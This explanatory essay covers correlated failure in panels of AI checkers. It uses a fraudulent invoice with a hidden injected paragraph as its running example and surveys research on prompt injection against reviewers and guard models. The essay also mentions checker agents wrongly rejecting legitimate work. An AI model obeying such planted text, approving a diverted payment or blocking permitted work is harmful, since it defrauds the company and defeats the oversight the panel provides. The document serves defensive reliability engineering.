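# Common-mode inputs: how one document can defeat several AI checkers at once

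## AI checkers, redundancy and the input they all read

An AI checker is an AI model or program that approves or rejects an action, an answer or a document. Judges, verifiers, reviewers and guard models are all checkers. A miss is when a checker approves something it should have stopped. Every checker misses sometimes, so organisations often use several to check the same item. A panel is a group of checkers whose verdicts are combined into one decision by a rule. The idea comes from engineering, where some aircraft carry three flight-control computers so that two can outvote a faulty third.

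Redundancy protects a system only to the extent that the redundant parts fail on different occasions. AI checkers often read the same material, such as a web page, a tool's output or an attached file, and a flaw in that material can mislead them all. A common-mode input is one input that reaches several checkers and makes them fail together. The problem is older than language models. In August 2023, for example, one flight plan stopped both the main and backup computers that process flight plans for British air traffic control. Language models give the problem a new form because a sentence in a document can change how they judge the document.

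### What checkers do, and why people use several

Some checkers review an AI agent's actions before they can affect the outside world. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages or making payments. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act freely inside an area called a sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, a second agent checks each action that would go beyond the sandbox and decides whether it may run. This second agent reads a shortened transcript, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use within OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the checker and it denied 7.

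Other checkers read finished work. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that search each proposed software change for bugs in parallel and then verify what they find, though a person still approves the change. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review at the AAAI-26 conference in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. Human reviewers read the same papers, and the AI gave no scores. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Google graded trial exam essays in Estonia, with results comparable to those of human graders.

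The Estonian exam board already has two experts mark each upper secondary essay without seeing each other's score. A third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30 per cent, which happened with 8.5 per cent of essays in 2024. Builders of AI systems reason similarly. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes one mode in which GPT writes a report and Claude reviews it, and another in which both answer the same question and a summary shows where their answers differ.

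There is some evidence that using checkers from different companies helps. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searches for proofs of an open problem in coding theory and submits each claimed proof to three models from three companies. In 3 of 12 cases, Google's Gemini approved a proof that OpenAI's GPT rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only checker would have announced a solution three times. No expert ruled on those three proofs, and a second reading by Gemini might also have raised the doubts. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combined three models from three providers for fact-checking. The panel was about two percentage points more accurate than either of two members alone, but showed no significant gain over the third, which was tested on a smaller sample. All three models worked from the same source document.

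A checker can be ordinary program code instead of a language model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a design in which a program tests whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total and whether the invoice date comes before the due date.

### An invoice with a message in it

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads the amount and bank account on each invoice and drafts a payment. Three checkers, each built on a different company's model, read the invoice and the draft, and the payment goes through only if all three approve. One supplier's invoice has an extra paragraph in pale type under the total, addressed to any AI that reads the page. It contains a new account number and a claim that the finance department has already confirmed the change. The new account belongs to a thief, who may be the supplier or someone who altered the file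 in transit.

Security researchers use similar cases. *A2AS* (2025) describes a hidden instruction in a normal-looking invoice that makes an assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. *AutoDojo* (2026) reproduces a test bill containing a message to the "AI assistant", written as if it came from the user, that requests a transfer before anything else happens. In a scenario from *GreyZone* (2026), an invoice from Contoso Ltd contains a note meant to redirect the payment. In one run, the agent picked a payee called Alice and then asked the user to confirm, as its instructions required. *GreyZone* counts an attack as successful only if the payment gets past that confirmation step. In the company with three checkers, the panel confirms the payment instead of a user.

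### The sum behind three checkers

Say that each checker misses 5 per cent of bad payments. That is a plausible figure: in tests on synthetic cases, Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's checker stopped 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent overstepped its task, and 99.3 per cent of injection attacks of three serious kinds. Now take 8,000 bad invoices. The first checker lets 400 through. If the second misses 5 per cent of those, 20 remain, and if the third misses 5 per cent of the 20, one payment goes out. In general terms,

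0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 per cent.

The result is the joint miss rate, the share of bad cases that every checker in the panel misses. Three mediocre checkers look as good as one excellent checker when judged by this rate.

The second step is weak because it assumes that the second checker does as well on the 400 invoices the first one missed as it does on all 8,000. Statisticians call this assumption independence, which means that one checker missing a case doesn't change the probability that another will miss it. But the 400 are not a random sample. If something in the invoices caused the first checker to miss them, the second checker faces it too. At the extreme, all three checkers miss the same 400 invoices, and the joint miss rate is 5 per cent, 400 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Formulas for dependent failure cover the cases between independence and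 this extreme.

The case for majority voting also assumes independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces it to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and votes independently. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes the general point that several layers of checks give little more protection than one when they fail for the same reasons.

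The 5 per cent miss rate understates the risk from an attacker. A miss rate is an average over the mixture of bad cases in a test, and a thief can use a different mixture. Once the thief finds wording that gets past all three checkers, the same wording can go on every invoice. The checkers may then miss close to 100 per cent of those invoices.

### Why text in a document can steer a checker

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, which the model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. This is an indirect injection because the applicant never uses the recruiter's system. The paragraph on the invoice is also an indirect injection.

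One document can defeat several AI checkers because it enters each checker's context window, the text that a model can take in at one time. The window also holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, any other documents the system has fetched and any tool outputs. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even the two small checkers that Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran on local machines in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* have windows of 131,072 and 262,144 tokens, so a whole invoice fits easily beside the instructions for judging it.

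David C explains that a language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them, so it cannot keep commands and data strictly apart as a database can. Developers can mark which passages are data, or train a model to give the developer's instructions priority. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability.

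### Reach and weakness

One input can defeat a whole panel only if it reaches every checker and every checker is vulnerable to it. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) models mathematically which reviewers a faulty source can reach, and treats separately whether those reviewers go wrong. In the invoice example, the first condition fails if one checker never receives the document and instead compares the account number in the draft with the company's own supplier register. The second fails if one checker reads the pale paragraph and rejects the payment because of it.

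In a large real-world example, the organisers of ICML 2026, an academic conference, put hidden text into the PDF of every submitted paper, instructing any AI that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They wanted to catch reviewers who had promised not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time in advance tests, and that the organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. The hidden text may not have reached some models because of how they read the PDF, and others may have read it but not followed it. The request was harmless, and models may be more likely to resist an order to approve a bad paper. Authors have tried such orders too. Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that the news agency Nikkei found seventeen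 papers with hidden prompts, some of which demanded a positive review.

A checker can fail even when it does not obey the text it reads. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that turns written access rules into a form a computer can enforce, then checks each resulting rule against the source document. The researchers planted 24 hostile sentences in the documents. For 19 of them, the system produced a well-formed rule that the check accepts by construction, because the rule matches the document. A payment checker that only tests whether a payment agrees with the invoice has the same defect. If the invoice is fraudulent, the checker correctly reports a match and the thief gets the money. The program that adds up the invoice lines cannot be persuaded by text, but it would also pass this payment because the arithmetic is right.

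The input does not have to be hostile, either. In He and Yu's running example, several reviewers consult the same outdated measurements before they agree to shut down part of a computer system. A supplier register that still lists a closed account would cause the same problem for invoice checks. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect with simulated tasks in which the records were sometimes stale. When two different models voted on evidence with a shared origin, and both had to approve, they let through 62.9 per cent of unsafe actions, almost as many as the 63.6 per cent that one of them approved alone on the shared evidence. The figure fell to 22.9 per cent when the second model read a separately maintained copy of the records. The checkers were very small models, and the advantage of a separate source did not appear in a further test on financial documents, so the size of the effect may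 not carry over to better checkers or other tasks.

Checkers can also agree on a wrong answer because they start from the same assumptions. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for security flaws, more than 80 agents judged a nonexistent flaw to be real, and a single practical test disproved it.

### How a panel reaches its decision

Under unanimity, a payment goes through only if every checker approves it. Under a majority rule, two approvals out of three are enough. A panel may also act on a single approval, though few would choose that for payments. The table repeats the earlier calculation for all three rules and shows how often each would reject a good payment, assuming that each checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them.

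| Rule for approving a payment | Bad payments that pass, if errors are independent | Bad payments that pass, if all three miss the same cases | Good payments blocked, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve (any one can veto) | 0.0125% | 5% | 14.3% |
| At least two approve | 0.725% | 5% | 0.725% |
| One approval is enough | 14.3% | 5% | 0.0125% |

The choice of rule for combining the checkers' verdicts matters a great deal when their errors are independent, but not for bad payments when all the checkers miss the same ones. In that case they all give the same verdict on each bad payment, so the rule doesn't change which ones get through.

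He and Yu treat these rules as cases of "m of q", where m approvals are needed from q reviewers. They then ask how few faults could affect enough reviewers to authorise an action. If three of five must approve and three of them read the same stale source, one fault is enough. Adding two more reviewers while still requiring three approvals doesn't help, because the three who share the source can still authorise the action. Requiring more approvals, or giving some reviewers a different source, can increase the number of faults needed.

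In practice, designers adjust a panel's rules to limit the errors that worry them most. Hobbs and Hinson count evidence against a claim only when two of their models agree on it, because false alarms waste an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker. Their panel accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the true claims than its strictest member did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

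### When every checker rejects

One input can also make a panel of checkers refuse legitimate work. A line on a genuine invoice saying that the supplier is under investigation for fraud might lead all three checkers to refuse it, and if each has a veto, the line needs to mislead only one. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted text can trap guard models in very long reasoning, which delays legitimate work without producing a verdict. Repeated refusals can stop more than the disputed action. OpenAI's checker, for example, interrupts Codex's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. Checkers can also make wrong rejections when there is no attack. In *Refute-or-Promote*, the agents unanimously dismissed a real software flaw, and only a human override recovered it.

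When approval must be unanimous, one failed checker can block it even if no document is at fault. The proof-search system of Xu and colleagues counted a checker that crashed or returned an unreadable answer as not approving. The same checker failed in this way in 10 of the 12 cases, so approval was impossible in those cases whatever the other two concluded. The runs finished normally, and the stored verdicts looked the same as considered rejections. Xu and colleagues recommend recording "no answer" separately from "no", so that an operator can see when a panel has stopped working.

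## What other engineers learned about common-cause failure

In what engineers call a common-cause failure, several redundant parts fail from one shared cause. Accident inquiries are among the best sources on these failures, because investigators can often recover the logs, the code and the parts. Inquiries into an air traffic control failure, a rocket launch and an airliner crash each show step by step how one cause made the backups fail too.

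### The flight plan that stopped two computers

On 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation, an airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied fully with international rules, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the plan to a European format, added waypoints (named positions along the route) and sent it on to Britain.

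There, a program picks out the part of each route that lies in UK airspace. It found the point where the flight would enter, then searched for where it would leave. The first candidate, a waypoint that Eurocontrol had added, was not in the airline's original plan, so the program correctly skipped it. It skipped the second for the same reason. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program accepted the match and so placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

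Since no such route can exist, the program raised a critical error. The computer then disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from air traffic controllers. The backup took over and received the same plan. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software, so it stopped too. NATS, the company that runs the system, found that the sequence took less than 20 seconds.

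Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the computers could handle about 800 an hour at busy times. Automatic processing stayed down for almost six hours. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the reviewers put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. There were no safety incidents, because the system had stopped instead of passing on bad data. In a company that uses AI checkers, the equivalent would be a panel that blocks every payment after reading one odd invoice.

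The same plan also hampered the repair. A message switch would keep the plan at the front of a queue until the processing system confirmed that it had finished. That confirmation never came, so each time engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and the system stopped again. NATS called the manufacturer after about four hours, and the manufacturer's engineers isolated the message about twenty minutes later.

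NATS identified six features that a plan needed to have, all at once, to cause the failure. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without meeting that combination. But by a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 15 million plans, that is one in five million. The system handled roughly three million plans a year, so its record was compatible with a failure of this kind about every 20 months.

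Even that calculation wrongly assumes that the software stayed the same. In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version would have set the plan aside for a person to handle and carried on with the rest. NATS had not known that this version contained a test for nonsensical routes. The manufacturer largely rewrote the software in 2021 to accommodate a change in the airspace, and the new version lacked the test. The millions of plans processed before the rewrite were therefore poor evidence about the program running in 2023.

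NATS and the manufacturer told the CAA reviewers that the backup existed mainly to cover hardware faults and broken connections. It could do that job well and still give no protection against a software fault. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving data that had just stopped the main computer.

### Ariane 5 and the assumption of random failure

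The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's position and movement, with one active and the other ready to take over. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes them as identical in hardware and software.

Both units calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and tried to store it in a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large, so the backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket veered, broke up and destroyed itself.

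The calculation served no purpose in flight. It helped align the unit before launch, and it continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because the older Ariane 4 had needed it to cope with a late pause in the countdown. The number could never get too large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that those three values either had a physical limit or a large margin of safety, but this was wrong for horizontal speed. Nobody tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory, although the board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

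The board traced the decision to shut the units down to a habit of considering only random hardware failures. Switching off a computer that breaks at random makes sense because the other one can take over. But if the program is wrong, this removes a working computer, and the other one is about to shut down too because it runs the same program. The board pointed out that both units were still working when they shut down. It argued that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

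### Two frozen sensors that agreed

In the British and Ariane 5 failures, every channel stopped. The failure on XL Airways Germany flight 888T is closer to what worries users of AI checkers, because two redundant parts kept working and gave the same wrong answer.

The aircraft, an Airbus A320, had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers use the sensors to keep it within limits. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) recounts that workers in Perpignan rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight without protecting the sensors. Water got inside them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, heaters keep the sensors' outer vanes free of ice, but the interiors are unheated. At about 32,000 feet the water froze, and two sensors stuck at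 around 4 degrees, a normal value for level cruise.

The crew had no warning because the two sensors stuck at almost the same time and at almost the same angle, according to the French accident investigators' findings, which Albright reproduces in a case study. If only one had frozen, its reading would soon have drifted away from the others. Later, during a check of the system that is meant to prevent a stall, the pilots slowed the aircraft and waited for the computers to intervene. The computers still had readings near 4 degrees, so they did nothing. A stall warning then sounded, which showed that the remaining sensor was working. The captain added power but could not control the steep climb that followed, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The BEA's *Information Sheet I* records that all seven people on board died.

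The sensors were one of several causes. The crew had no training for this kind of flight, and they improvised the check at about 3,000 feet. Airbus's manual for such flights specified 14,000 feet, which would have given them far more room to recover.

A later incident shows how redundant computers can discard the right answer. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on an Airbus A321 froze during a climb out of Bilbao. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German accident investigators, explains that the computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject any that differs from it by more than a set amount. If two sensors are stuck at 4 degrees and the working one reads 10, the average is 6. Each frozen sensor is then off by 2 degrees and the working sensor by 4, so the computers are most likely to reject the working one.

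This happened over Spain, where the computers wrongly treated the angle as dangerously high and pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. During the upset, they rejected the working sensor. A fault message then named that sensor, and the crew switched off the unit connected to it, but this didn't help. Technicians on the ground studied the readings and suggested that the other two sensors might have frozen. Once the crew switched off the unit connected to one of those sensors, the computers dropped the protection that was forcing the nose down, and the pilots regained normal handling. Airbus advised crews in the interim to switch off two of the three units if this happened again. EASA's *Navigation* (2015), a European safety directive on replacing the sensors, applies to the whole A320 family.

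### A weakness in every channel and a trigger that reaches them all

A latent fault is an existing weakness that has no effect until some input triggers it. The British computers had one from the day of the 2021 rewrite, and a flight plan with six particular features triggered it. On Ariane 5, the latent fault was the unprotected conversion, which was harmless until a faster rocket produced a larger number. On flight 888T, it was water in two sensors, and cold temperatures triggered it.

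Which event counts as the trigger depends on where the analysis starts. David and Sartorius treat the careless rinse as an active failure that exposed an older weakness: the tests that certified the sensors as watertight could differ from conditions on a real aircraft. The rinse is the trigger if the analysis starts from the certification, and the cold is the trigger if it starts from the wet sensors. Both accounts are useful because each identifies a different point where someone could have prevented the failure.

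Nuclear engineers have a more systematic way to describe such events. Nuclear plants have several pumps, valves and generators for each safety task, and a shared failure among them could be catastrophic. *Guidelines on Modeling Common-Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1998, separates the root cause of a part's failure from the coupling factor, which is the reason its partners failed with it.

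Suppose debris in a tank clogs two pumps. The debris is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both pumps draw from the same tank. An engineer can filter the water, which deals with the root cause, or give each pump its own tank, which removes the coupling. Filtering stops only the debris the engineer has thought of, while separate tanks also help against unexpected contamination, as long as it doesn't get into both.

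The Commission's guides group coupling factors under headings such as hardware design, manufacturing quality, operation, maintenance and environment. Redundant parts may share a design error, a badly written maintenance procedure or a hot room. The environment includes whatever flows through the part, such as the water in a pump. For a computer or an AI checker, the nearest equivalent to that water is its input.

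Several coupling factors can act together. The two British computers shared a design and received the same message. A different program in the backup might have processed that message, and the same program would have handled other messages. All three sensors on flight 888T had the same design, went through the same cleaning and were exposed to the same cold air, yet one kept working. A shared cause can defeat a system without disabling every part. If two out of three parts are enough to control the result, the cause only has to disable two.

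Safety engineers in chemical plants and refineries ask similar questions. The standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist on matters such as physical separation, diversity, maintenance procedures, staff training and control of the environment. Engineers use the answers to help estimate the beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures whose causes also disable its redundant counterparts.

### Six kinds of diversity

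If redundant parts fail together because they are alike, one remedy is to make them different. Preckshot's 1994 report for the Commission, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), sets out six kinds of difference. It addresses the concern that one software error could disable all the redundant computers that shut down a reactor in an emergency. The table lists the six kinds, with a rough counterpart for each in the company that uses AI checkers to approve payments.

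| Kind of diversity | What differs | Possible counterpart in invoice checking |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The approach or technology used for the task | A language model and an ordinary program |
| Equipment | The make or type of hardware | Checkers that run on different companies' servers |
| Functional | The protective action, such as inserting control rods or injecting boron | One control blocks a payment, another delays it so that staff can recall it |
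| Human | The people who design, build and maintain the parts | Separate teams write the checkers' instructions |
| Software | The programs, written by different teams for the same goal | Models from different companies |
| Signal | The quantities that the parts measure | One checker reads the invoice, another the supplier register |

Each kind removes only some coupling factors. Equipment diversity would not have helped the British computers if both had still run the same program. Software diversity might have prevented the failure, and NATS uses it for radar and for radio contact with aircraft. The company told the CAA reviewers that the main obstacle to wider use is the cost of developing, integrating and approving a second program. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that used it for flight plans. Software diversity also gives less protection than one might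 expect. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Different software could not have unfrozen the sensors on flight 888T. Even three excellent programs from three companies could all have reported an angle of attack of 4 degrees if they received the same two stuck readings. The aircraft needed signal diversity, meaning channels that measure different physical quantities, so that one can reveal a problem even if another gives a false reading.

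In a nuclear reactor, for example, a power surge raises the number of neutrons in the core and can also raise the temperature and pressure of the coolant. A protection system can shut the reactor down when any of these passes a limit. A fault in the neutron detectors doesn't affect the pressure gauges, because the two instruments measure different things and work on different principles.

NUREG/CR-6303 ranks the ways to achieve signal diversity by effectiveness. The best is to measure different quantities through different physical effects, as with neutrons and pressure. The second best is to measure different quantities through the same physical effect, such as pressure in one place and flow in another when both instruments sense a pressure difference. The weakest is to measure the same quantity with another set of similar sensors, as the three angle-of-attack sensors on an A320 do.

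Yet flight 888T did have some signal diversity. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. With two sensors frozen, the weights no longer matched, and Albright's case study reports that a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display. The crew didn't notice it. Comparing the weights had exposed a fault that was hidden by the sensors' agreement, but the mismatch couldn't stop the test, and the message didn't indicate that the sensors were the cause.

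The crew over Spain used the same principle by hand. They doubted their instruments, so they looked up the speed the aircraft should have at its current pitch and engine power and compared it with the displayed speed. That ruled out one explanation for the aircraft's behaviour. People on the ground had to examine the readings to find the right one.

A second signal is useful only if it responds to the particular danger. Suppose a thief changes the account number on a genuine invoice. A checker that consults the warehouse's delivery records has an independent source, but it approves the payment because the goods did arrive. Comparing the account number with the supplier register would reveal the change, and so would phoning the supplier, if the phone number comes from the company's files and not from the invoice.

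NUREG/CR-6303 also describes how to test whether a design has enough diversity. The analyst divides the system into blocks, assumes that all identical blocks fail at once, and checks whether the rest of the system can still protect the plant in each type of accident. The analyst doesn't need to know how the shared failure would happen or how likely it is.

### What carries over to AI checkers

The analyst's exercise applies to the company with three invoice checkers. Its models come from three companies, so they are not strictly identical blocks, but all are open to prompt injection and all read the same file. A cautious analyst would therefore assume that they fail together. If nothing else would stop a bad invoice before it reaches the bank, the design fails the test.

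This panel does worse than the A320 on the ranking of signals. The aircraft had three separate sensors, one of which stayed free of ice, whereas three models that read one PDF are more like three computers wired to a single sensor. Changing the models is easier than writing a second air traffic program, since it may take little more than a new account with another provider. That makes software diversity tempting for AI systems, even where a different source of evidence would do more good.

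Backups for AI checkers can also fail the way they did in the British computers and Ariane 5. A spare copy of a checker helps when the first copy crashes because a server is down. When the document itself caused the crash, sending it to an identical spare risks a second crash. Automatic retries would resend it anyway, as the British message switch did. Setting the document aside for a person after the first unexplained failure would keep the other invoices moving.

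The A321's rejected sensor shows the danger of dismissing a checker because it disagrees. Some organisations may score each checker by how often it matches the majority, then replace or ignore the one with the worst score. If one poisoned document has misled the others, this procedure removes the only checker that got it right. When a single checker objects to a payment, someone should investigate the evidence behind the objection before concluding that the checker is faulty.

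Estimates of how often shared failures happen are much harder to transfer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database of common-cause failures covers events from 1980 onwards, and many plants use similar types of pumps and valves for decades. An AI provider may replace a model after only months. If 10,000 checks produce no known joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, by the rule of thumb used for the flight plans. At that rate, a company that handles many payments could reach its first failure quickly, and by then it might be using a different model with no record.

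A new model can also lack a protection that nobody knew the old one had, as happened with the air traffic software in 2021. Investigators could find the rule that the programmers had omitted by reading that software's design document. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no line of code to inspect for a missing rule. An organisation that changes a checker therefore has to retest the whole panel, including on cases that the old version handled well.

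The biggest difference is that accidents are unintended. Nobody designed the flight plan of 28 August 2023 to stop the British system, and its six features came together by chance after millions of plans without them. An attacker who knows that a panel has a shared weakness can search for a trigger instead of waiting for chance. A latent fault that would cause an accident once in several years can then cause a loss the day someone finds it. The engineers' methods for finding shared weaknesses are therefore more useful for AI checkers than their figures for how rarely such weaknesses cause accidents.

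## How to calculate the chance that all checkers fail together

The three invoice checkers would have a joint miss rate of 0.0125 per cent if their errors were independent and 5 per cent if their misses were identical. Most real panels fall somewhere between these two cases. Reliability engineers have several ways to work out where, and the simplest uses a single number called the beta factor.

### The beta factor

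The beta factor splits each checker's misses into a shared part and an individual part. With a miss rate of 5 per cent and a beta factor of 0.2, a fifth of the misses come from causes that defeat every checker at once. That is 1 per cent of all bad payments. The remaining 4 per cent are each checker's own mistakes, which the calculation treats as independent. The joint miss rate is then roughly

0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.010064, or about 1 per cent.

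This is about 80 times the independent figure. Out of 8,000 bad invoices, about 80 get through instead of one. A fourth checker would hardly help, because it would reduce only the chance that all the checkers fail independently, which is already negligible. It would not change the shared 1 per cent.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites an earlier hardware study in which known beta factors ranged from 0.07 to 0.4. For the three invoice checkers, that range gives joint miss rates from 0.36 to 2 per cent. The same study considered a system that works if two of its three parts work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each part could fail 1.8 per cent of the time if the parts failed independently, but only 0.5 per cent with a realistic allowance for shared causes.

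Littlewood doubts that one constant factor is enough. Suppose that better instructions halve each checker's miss rate to 2.5 per cent. If beta stays at 0.2, the joint miss rate halves too. But if the new instructions remove only individual mistakes, the shared 1 per cent remains and beta rises to 0.4. Each checker would then miss half as many bad payments when tested alone, but the panel would let through as many as before. Littlewood found little hard evidence about which outcome is more common.

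### The correlation between two checkers

The beta factor assumes that shared causes defeat every checker. A more flexible measure is phi, the correlation between two checkers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are uncorrelated and positive when the checkers miss the same cases more often than independence predicts. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out,

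joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the independent estimate, and the second corrects it for correlation. The formula is exact, whatever causes the correlation. For two checkers that each miss 5 per cent, the independent estimate is 0.25 per cent and the square root is 4.75 per cent. The independent estimate is so small that even a weak correlation matters. A phi of 0.2 adds 0.95 percentage points and brings the joint miss rate to 1.2 per cent, almost five times the independent estimate.

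The formula can also give phi from test results. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2 per cent, so phi is about 0.43.

Phi and the beta factor are close when miss rates are low and equal. In the invoice example, a beta of 0.2 corresponds to a phi of 0.19. Unlike beta, phi can be negative, which happens when one checker tends to catch what the other misses.

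Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the formula applies only when both checkers are given the same input. A tester might instead write one fraudulent invoice to fool the first checker and a differently worded one to fool the second. If both invoices succeed, the tester knows that each checker is vulnerable to that type of fraud, but not whether any single invoice would fool both.

The phi values for each pair also don't determine how often three checkers all fail together. Suppose each checker misses 5 per cent of invoices and every pair has a phi of 0.2. Each pair then misses 1.2 per cent of invoices together. All three checkers miss that 1.2 per cent if the pairs fail on the same invoices, but there may be no invoices that all three miss if each pair fails on different ones.

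### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing the work. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million cases.

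Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

Shared failures crossed the country. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of them. Independence predicts less than one shared failure for this pair. Even so, phi for the pair is only 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed on 613 other tests. Phi can reach 1 only if the two failure rates are equal. Otherwise its maximum, where p₁ is the lower rate, is

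√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))),

which for these two programs is 0.59. A middling phi can therefore mean that one checker adds nothing to the other, and Yang reports phi alongside its maximum for this reason.

Some of the shared faults were mathematical misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

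Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, and three of his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They objected that the programs were small, that students had written them by a casual process, and that 200 tests were too few before accepting one. They added that UCLA's own work had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that they could find no sign that UCLA had tested for independence. Counting identical faults could not show whether failures were independent, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the one their critics recommended, in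 which researchers had also rejected independence.

The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because the longest program had about 1,000 lines and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two repeats of the experiment with AI coding agents, both of which found substantial shared failure.

Redundancy still helped. According to the reply, a majority vote among three of the programs failed 0.004 per cent of the time, averaged over all possible trios, against an average of 0.07 per cent for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 0.0001 per cent of the time, judging by their individual rates. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

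### Why separately built checkers miss the same cases

The students' programs failed together partly because parts of the problem were hard for almost everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already built a model on this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their model considers all the programs that different teams might write for a task, and assigns each input the share of those programs that would fail on it. This share is now usually called the input's difficulty. A bad invoice's difficulty is the share of all the checkers the company might have chosen that would miss it.

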